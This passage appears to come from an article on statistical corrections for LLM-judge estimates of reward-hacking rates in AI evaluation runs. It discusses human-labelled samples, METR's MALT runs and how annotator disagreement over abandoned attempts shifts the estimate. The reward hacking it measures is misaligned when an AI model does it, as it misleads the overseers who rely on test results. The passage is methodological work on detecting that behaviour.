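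In Fiedler's simulations, the weighted correction worked better with weak judges than the Rogan-Gladen formula did, but it generally needs a human-labelled sample from each model under evaluation. The usual versions also assume that the team chose the sample without regard to earlier results, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* describes extensions that relax this assumption. MALT's 2,690 reviewed runs wouldn't work as such a sample. METR searched for behaviours of concern or told the model to produce them, which is why 62% of the runs contain one, and METR says the label frequencies aren't meaningful base rates.

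Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, the correction is only as accurate as the human labels. Suppose a second annotator reads the same 500 runs, counts abandoned attempts as hacks, and marks 40 runs as hacks where the first annotator marked 25. The simple correction then gives 9.0% − (9.2% − 8.0%) = 7.8%, which is outside the interval based on the first annotator's labels. More runs would narrow both intervals but not the gap between the two estimates. The team can decide whether abandoned attempts count as hacks and have both annotators relabel the sample, or it can publish both rates with the labeling rule used for each.
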